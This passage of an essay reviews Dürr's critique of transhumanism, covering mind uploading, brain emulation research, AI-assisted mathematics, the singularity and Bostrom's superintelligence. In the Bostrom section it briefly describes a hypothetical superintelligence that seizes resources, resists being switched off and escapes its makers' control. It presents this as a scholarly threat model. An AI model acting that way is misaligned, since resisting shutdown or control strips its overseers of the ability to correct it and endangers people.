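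The weak point is the gradual case. The chips preserve everything she says and does, so her sincerity is no evidence about her experience, and a person whose experience was fading might really be mistaken in this way. Still, critics have to accept a strange consequence, and Dürr doesn't ask them to. He lists Chalmers's 2010 article on the singularity among his references on uploading but doesn't answer the argument in the chapter. Chalmers also rejects materialism, which makes him an awkward opponent for Dürr. He thinks consciousness is something beyond the physical facts and that laws of nature tie it to how a system is organised.

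Even if an upload is conscious, it might be a new person with someone else's memories. The problem is clearest when two copies run at once. Suppose a computer starts two uploads of Anna, and one hears good news while the other hears bad news. One is now happy and the other is not, so they are two different people. If both were Anna, they would be the same person. Both continue her pattern equally, so continuing the pattern can't be enough to make something Anna.

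Patternists can respond in several ways. They can say that Anna survives only if there is exactly one copy, but then her survival depends on whether a technician in another room presses a button twice. They can treat "Anna" as the name of a type, like a novel that exists in many printed copies. This avoids the contradiction, but a copy that is about to die may take little comfort from the existence of another. Or they can follow Derek Parfit, who argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters in survival is that someone in the future continues one's memories, intentions and character, not that this person is identical to oneself. Two people can do that as well as one. Parfit's answer is consistent, but it changes the promise of uploading, because Anna wanted to live on herself.

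Kurzweil feels the problem too. He admits that if someone scanned him in his sleep and built a duplicate, he would hardly regard the duplicate as himself, since he would still be lying there. He thinks gradual replacement would preserve him, yet it could end with exactly the same machine. Chalmers likewise regards gradual uploading as the safest kind, because someone who survives the replacement of one per cent of her brain can presumably survive the next one per cent. Dürr could have made much more of this. He complains that transhumanists never explain what kind of thing the pattern is supposed to be, but the duplication problem remains even if they do. (Christians who expect God to raise the dead need an answer to it as well, because God could presumably make two copies.)

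### Brain emulation in 2025 and 2026

Brain research has made great progress, but nobody is close to Moravec's operation. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to show every signal. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the online summary of their report, lists the best results as about 80 per cent of the brain in zebrafish larvae and half of the roughly 300 neurons in a worm. Researchers have mapped the complete wiring, or connectome, of the worm and of the adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons. The largest such maps in mice and humans cover about one cubic millimetre, which is 0.00007 per cent of the human brain.

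Recent research on flies tests the view of the mind as information. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) describes a simulated fly whose controller has the structure of a real fly's connectome. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) reports that such wiring can link sensation to movement without training. This is encouraging for people who think much of the mind lies in the pattern of connections. But *The cyborg fly* (2026) reports that reflexes survive a switch to engineered actuators but coordination needs stand-ins. Fuchs would expect something like this, because he thinks the brain works as part of a body.

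According to Dueweke (2025) of the Allen Institute, a research centre in Seattle, researchers used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a whole mouse cortex with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. This is a different task from reading a particular mouse's memories out of its brain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* similarly distinguishes scanning a brain from "functionalization", which means working out what the scanned parts do. Nobody can yet reliably infer function from structure, and Zanichelli and colleagues regard it as an open question which biological details an emulation needs.

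Cost is a further obstacle. Mapping a neuron cost about $16,500 in the original worm project and costs roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) shows the price falling towards one dollar by 2030, which would cut the total to $86 billion. Mammalian brains may cost more per neuron because their cells are larger and harder to trace. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and that correcting the computer's tracing errors by hand would cost another $7–21 billion.

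These methods also fit poorly with Chalmers's philosophical argument, which is strongest when surgeons replace a living brain bit by bit. To map a connectome, researchers kill the animal, preserve its brain, slice it and photograph the slices. If anyone extends this research to upload a human being, they will probably build a copy after death, the procedure that leaves the most doubt about whether the person survives. Zanichelli and colleagues leave consciousness and the preservation of personality out of their report.

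### Replacing the human being

Dürr's third step starts from the early twentieth century, when a "computer" was an office worker who did long calculations by fixed rules. Alan Turing designed his universal machine of 1936 as an idealised version of such a worker. He later wrote that a man with paper, pencil and rubber, "subject to strict discipline", is in effect a universal machine. Dürr infers that machines can take over only the mental work that people have already reduced to rules, and that they can replace only people whose work has shrunk to such functions.

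The AI results of 2026 refute this as a claim about what machines can do. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). He found it with Claude, the company's AI, and said he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

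Checking the proof is the kind of work Dürr has in mind, but finding it is not. The rules of logic determine which steps are allowed, not which ones a mathematician should take, and in 167 years nobody had found a routine for solving this problem. Turing proved in 1936 that no machine can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof.

Claude still runs on chips that carry out instructions, as Dürr could reply, but this no longer limits the tasks a machine can take over. His preferred term, "extended intelligence", which he borrows from Joichi Ito, fits the case better because a human and a machine worked together. It fits less well towards the end, when by Alpöge's own account the machine was ahead.

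These results also bear on Dreyfus's objection. Dreyfus wrote that the only legitimate argument for the view that the mind works like a computer would be an actual or possible machine with comparable intelligence. By that standard, Claude's success is evidence for the view, but not very strong evidence, because a machine might prove theorems without working like a mathematician, just as aeroplanes fly without working like birds.

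The proof doesn't show whether Claude understands it. Dürr borrows an old distinction from the philosopher Bruno Bérard between *ratio*, the power to calculate, and *intellectus*, the power to grasp what the calculation means. He also uses Searle's story of a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without knowing a word of the language. The Lean checker shows that correctness doesn't require understanding, since it verifies millions of lines and understands none of them. If understanding means being able to explain an idea and use it in new problems, tests can reveal how much of it an AI has. But no theorem can settle the matter if understanding means a conscious experience of insight. Searle's view only partly supports Dürr's because, as Dürr acknowledges, Searle thinks that the brain is itself a machine and that an artificial one with the same causal powers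 could think.

It would be risky to base human dignity on a list of things that computers cannot do. *Künstliche Intelligenz und Transhumanismus*, an article in the German Catholic magazine Herder Korrespondenz, argues that the decisive question is not which last ability people can still claim as theirs alone. Dürr could consistently agree. A machine that did every task better than a person could take her place only if her value lay in the tasks. Functionalism is a theory of what minds are and has no bearing on what they are worth, so a functionalist can love her children as much as anyone and refuse to exchange them for more capable ones.

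Moravec does draw the conclusion Dürr fears. In *Pigs in Cyberspace* he imagines uploaded humans living in clumsy simulated bodies among faster artificial minds. To keep up, they buy better programs from the AIs and replace their own mental processes with them, until they have become much like their competitors. Moravec says that the resulting bodiless mind could "in no sense be considered any longer human". This is Dürr's best evidence that the hope of saving human beings by uploading them can end in their abolition. But in Moravec's scenario economic competition pushes people to buy these programs, and an uploaded person who could afford to stay as she was would have no reason to buy them.

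## The singularity and superintelligence as hopes of salvation

Moravec expects competition with faster minds to change people step by step. Vinge and Kurzweil expect a more abrupt change, the singularity. In chapter 8 of *Homo Novus*, Dürr presents the singularity as the transhumanists' version of the last things. He also makes his most political argument there, that people who look to a superintelligence for safety will end up as its subjects.

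### Acceleration and a break

Dürr adopts a definition by Amnon Eden, David Pearce and others, who find two elements in every version of the singularity: accelerating technical progress and a resulting break in history so deep that nobody can foresee what follows. The name comes from black holes, which illustrate this break. At a black hole's centre, physicists' equations give infinite values for quantities such as density, and no light from inside its boundary, the event horizon, can reach an observer outside. In 1983 Vinge wrote that once people had created an intelligence greater than their own, history would reach a point as hard to see through as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole".

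The evidence for acceleration comes mainly from computer chips. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year. He later lengthened the interval, which Dürr gives as eighteen or twenty-four months. Something that doubles every *d* years grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* years, so small differences in the doubling time become very large ones:

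| Doubling time | Growth in 10 years | Growth in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1,024-fold | 1,048,576-fold |
| 18 months | about 102-fold | about 10,300-fold |
| 24 months | 32-fold | 1,024-fold |

Kurzweil extended the pattern from chips to technology and culture in general, and called it the "law of accelerating returns". Krüger (2021) explains in *“The Singularity is near!” Visions of Artificial Intelligence in Posthumanism and Transhumanism* that Kurzweil expected this law to take over from Moore's around 2020, with a growth rate that itself grows exponentially. In 1999 he calculated that an affordable PC would match the computing power of a human brain around 2023. In 2005 he predicted the singularity for 2045. He expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

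Dürr writes that a curve of this kind shoots upwards at a certain point, but the apparent bend is an optical effect that depends on the scale of the axes. A quantity that doubles every two years grows by the same factor every decade. Even with Kurzweil's faster growth, the quantity is finite at every date, so acceleration alone doesn't produce a break.

In 1965, the British mathematician Irving John Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever. He argued that, because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

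The outcome then depends on how long each round takes. Suppose a machine needs two years to design a successor twice as capable, and each successor does the same in half the time. The rounds take two years, one year, six months and so on, which adds up to four years, after which capability would be infinite. Physical limits would prevent that, but growth could be extremely fast before they took effect. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, however, the rounds may stay the same length or get longer, and capability would then not become infinite at any particular date. Good showed how an explosion could happen, but not that it must.

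The forecast is older than the computer. In *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), the novelist Samuel Butler argued that people were creating their own successors. He thought machines were developing much faster than living bodies ever had and would one day reproduce without human help. Human beings would then be to machines "what the horse and dog are to man". Butler concluded that people should destroy every machine immediately, whereas Vinge and Kurzweil make much the same forecast and welcome it.

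### Where the religious parallels hold

Dürr compares the singularity with several Christian beliefs about God and the end of the world, including the belief that the reality beyond the end defies description. He calls the singularity a secularised *mysterium*, borrowing a phrase that the theologian Rudolf Otto made famous for the holy, which both terrifies and attracts people. Kurzweil says we can contemplate the singularity only as we look at the sun, by squinting at it from the corner of an eye. Krüger cites the philosopher Diane Proudfoot, who noticed that in the eleventh century Anselm of Canterbury wrote similarly about the light in which God dwells.

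Anselm and Vinge use similar language, but for different reasons. Anselm thought God was too great for any created mind. Vinge's more ordinary reason is that nobody can reliably predict the plans of someone much cleverer. Krüger adds that Christians have been less reticent than this comparison suggests. The Book of Revelation describes the New Jerusalem, the city of the saved, in great detail.

The idea of a new creation fits better, at least in Kurzweil's case. He imagines intelligence spreading through the matter and energy of the universe until the universe "wakes up". In an invented conversation in *The Singularity Is Near*, someone asks him whether his new religion has a God, and he answers, "Not yet, but there will be." This reverses the Christian order, in which God exists first and then makes the world. Dürr also credits Vinge with the remark that God is what mind becomes when it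 has outgrown our comprehension, but Vinge was quoting the physicist Freeman Dyson.

Dürr reads the hope of surviving into this new world as a secular form of the resurrection of the dead. For him, the main difference is that Christians base their hope on something they believe has already happened, the resurrection of Jesus, while transhumanists base theirs on a forecast. A larger difference, which he doesn't develop, is that the Christian promise is above all for the dead, whereas the singularity would come too late for nearly everyone who has ever lived. Tipler is an exception, because he expects computers at the end of time to recreate the dead. Kurzweil mostly promises the living that they need not die, but he says only that they will live as long as they want, which he distinguishes from living for ever.

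The last parallel is a threat. Dürr thinks transhumanists offer survival to those who merge with the machines and extinction to everyone else, so people must be ready to give up their present finite lives for a future one. This resembles a preacher's call to repent before it is too late, but there is no judge, and people's moral conduct does not affect whether they survive. Krüger points out that the writers he studied offer immortality to every living person, which is more generous than most Christian teaching about the last judgement. The threat comes from the competition between humans and machines, and it is much more prominent in Moravec than in Kurzweil.

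### Teilhard's different ending

Teilhard de Chardin is a difficult case for Dürr because he combined much of this vision with Christian faith. He expected that computers would multiply the brain's powers and that human minds would join in a worldwide collective consciousness, the "noosphere". He also thought it absurd to try to describe how this would end.

Dürr finds three differences between Teilhard and the transhumanists. First, Teilhard thought spirit would permeate matter and love would unite its elements, so he did not expect the new reality to replace living bodies. Second, he considered human beings irreplaceable and thought the universe would reach its goal through them, which is why the theologian Ilia Delio calls him an "ultrahumanist". Third, he believed that evolution leads to a God who exists before and beyond the process. He thought union with this God makes each person more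 fully distinct, whereas Dürr thinks individuals would lose themselves in the whole in the singularity.

The third difference, Teilhard's belief in a God who already exists, separates him from every secular transhumanist. The other two apply only to some transhumanists. Vinge wrote that he wanted "man to be a continuing participant", and Pearce expects future minds to keep a biological core. Dürr therefore has to rely mostly on the third difference, which only readers who share Teilhard's belief in God can see as an advantage.

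### Bostrom and the technical Leviathan

Dürr takes his definition of superintelligence from Bostrom, who describes three possible forms. A system might do everything a human mind can do but much faster, combine many smaller intellects into a far more capable whole, or think at least as fast as a human and much better. Bostrom also describes a "crossover" point, after which the system contributes more to its own improvement than its developers do.

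Dürr objects to calling such systems intelligent in the human sense because he agrees with Fuchs that only their users understand anything. Like the philosopher Theodor Adorno, he describes human intelligence as the "power of judgement", which includes the ability to resist what is given. A machine without judgement can answer questions but cannot decide what is worth wanting, so Dürr thinks people should not let it make their political decisions.

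Bostrom could accept nearly all of this. His definition concerns what a system can do, and he argues that great ability is compatible with almost any goal. A machine whose only goal was to produce as many paperclips as possible might be brilliant at it. Almost any goal would also give the machine a reason to acquire resources and stop people from switching it off. Bostrom concludes that if someone builds a superintelligence before anyone knows how to give it acceptable goals, it may well end humanity. Dürr's distinction between calculation and judgement makes this warning easier to understand.

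Dürr then asks whether a superintelligence would be a "technical Leviathan". He draws on Hobbes's bargain, in which people obey a ruler in return for protection. Hobbes thought the fear of violent death drives people to accept it. The bargain doesn't remove the danger, because a ruler strong enough to protect everyone can also kill anyone. Dürr thinks transhumanists propose a similar bargain. They warn that machines will outcompete humans, as humans outcompeted other animals, and advise people to survive by cooperating or merging with the machines.

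Dürr takes the next step of his argument from Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who supported the Nazis. Schmitt saw Hobbes's state as the first great machine of the technical age, which people value because it works, whether or not they think it is just. Dürr believes AI attracts people for the same reason, since a precise machine seems neutral in their disputes. But somebody still chooses the questions it answers. People today also hand over decisions gradually and without noticing, whereas Hobbes's subjects at least made an explicit agreement.

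The best illustration comes from Good. Krüger reports that in 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, Good expected American and Russian ultraintelligent machines to merge into a world government and guarantee lasting peace. Such a government would be very close to Hobbes's sovereign in electronic form. Bostrom discusses a comparable idea, the "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making body at the top. He describes this possible Leviathan without recommending obedience to it, because he thinks a singleton could turn out well or terribly.

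Dürr warns both that AI gives power to the people who program it and that the technical Leviathan will be a system nobody can control. Both could come true, one after the other, but they call for different remedies. Courts and parliaments can restrain a powerful company, but if a machine is going to escape its makers' control, they would have to act before anyone builds it.

### Power over one's fate

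Kurzweil writes of the singularity that "we will gain power over our fates." Dürr compares this with Vinge's statement that after it "a new reality rules". He hears a political meaning in "rules", although he admits that he may be reading too much into the word. If people can survive only by joining the technical system, they have to live on its terms. Morphological freedom, the right to choose one's own form, becomes the ability to adapt to whatever form the system requires. Dürr borrows the phrase "identification with the aggressor" from the sociologist Dierk Spreen to describe responding to a threatening technology by making it part of oneself.

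Dürr finds the same reversal between generations. C. S. Lewis wrote that the power of human beings to make themselves what they please means the power of some to make others what *they* please. Bostrom replies that a child whose parents selected her genes has as much choice over her life as one whose genes arose by chance, and may have more if the selection made her healthier and more talented. Dürr answers that nobody today can know what a posthuman society will consider valuable. That is a good objection to ambitious redesign, but it has much less force against preventing a painful disease, which future people are very likely to dislike as well.

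The larger paradox depends on whether people have an alternative. People rely on sewers and vaccines, but few feel ruled by them. Reliance becomes submission when somebody else can set the terms and nobody can leave. Dürr is right that a choice between merging with machines and dying would be a poor sort of freedom, but governments might be able to limit the competition that forces this choice, and he doesn't show that they must fail. His paradox is also an objection only to the promise that merging will make us free. If that promise is false, a future in which machines outclass us would be worse, but it would be just as likely.

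### Emergencies that have not happened yet

Dürr worries that transhumanists use predicted dangers to justify political measures in the present. In 2004 Kurzweil argued that society's highest priority in the twenty-first century should be to keep defensive technologies ahead of destructive ones. Dürr replies that research on defences can create the means of attack and so prolong the danger. He draws on the philosopher Giorgio Agamben's work on the "state of exception", in which a government suspends ordinary law because of an emergency. An emergency that lies in the future can last indefinitely, and whoever declares it gains a great deal of power.

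Good's 1965 essay begins with a sentence that Krüger quotes: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." A government that believed this would have a reason to hurry and to dismiss objections. But according to James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good wrote in 1998 that "survival" should probably be replaced by "extinction". A government that believed the later version would have a reason to stop the research, perhaps also by using emergency powers.

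So Dürr's worry applies to people who want to ban superintelligence as much as to those who want to build it. But it doesn't justify ignoring every predicted emergency, because some are real. Governments have to prepare for pandemics before anyone falls ill. They can reduce the risk Dürr describes by publishing their evidence and setting expiry dates for emergency measures.

### Hope, warning and forecast

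Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made a similar comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He found that Moravec, Kurzweil and others follow the same pattern as ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers, who felt alienated from the present world and looked forward to a new one in which people would have glorious new bodies. Geraci also studied how researchers can benefit from the vision, such as by gaining prestige and funding. Dürr cites him briefly on the apocalyptic pattern. Dürr's interest is more political, and as a theologian he judges the hope by a Christian one that he thinks is true.

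Krüger warns against treating the singularity as one idea. He separates the physics of black holes, the theory of self-improving machines and the cultural history of progress, and he thinks scholars who blend them make the whole look more coherent and scientific than it is. He also finds sources for the idea outside the churches. Eighteenth-century writers such as Edward Gibbon already believed that progress accelerates, and Americans have long pictured science as a frontier to cross. Dürr replies in a footnote that he is studying the idea's political influence, and that many people experience it as a single, plausible vision. This is a fair reason to describe the vision as a whole, but not to judge its parts together, because someone can accept Good's argument and reject Kurzweil's promise of immortality.

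The distinction matters most for Bostrom. Kurzweil expects technology to defeat death, and he treats his law of accelerating returns as a guarantee that history will end well, as God's faithfulness is in the Book of Revelation. "Salvation" is a reasonable word for that. Bostrom offers no such guarantee in *Superintelligence*. He argues about what is likely to happen if people build a superintelligent machine carelessly, and spends most of the book on how to avoid it. Dürr partly concedes this when he calls Bostrom's discussion "somewhat more sober". The religious vocabulary suits Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia" (2008) much better, where he writes in the voice of a blissful posthuman, but readers can find the warning in *Superintelligence* convincing without sharing that hope.

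A forecast can also be true whatever hopes it resembles. Columbus, as Krüger notes, believed that the end of the world was approaching, and he still reached land. But if religious motives would lead people to predict the singularity whatever the evidence, their predictions give us little reason to expect it. In 1993 the computer scientist Pattie Maes reported that futurists tended to expect immortality to arrive when they were about seventy. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala later examined 257 predictions about AI and did not find this pattern, but they found that both experts and amateurs favoured dates fifteen to twenty years ahead. This is a good reason to distrust the dates. Good's argument has to be judged separately, by finding out whether machines speed up the design of better machines.

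By late 2026 there was evidence that AI was speeding up its own development. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an outside team spent eleven weeks examining the company's work. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and AI assistance accounts for roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration. The estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the analysis, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. People still take part in every round, so this is not yet the machine Good imagined, but it is the feedback he described. In 2021 Dürr discussed that feedback mainly as something transhumanists believe in. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil still expects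 human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045, a date that was forty years away when he first announced it and is now nineteen years away.
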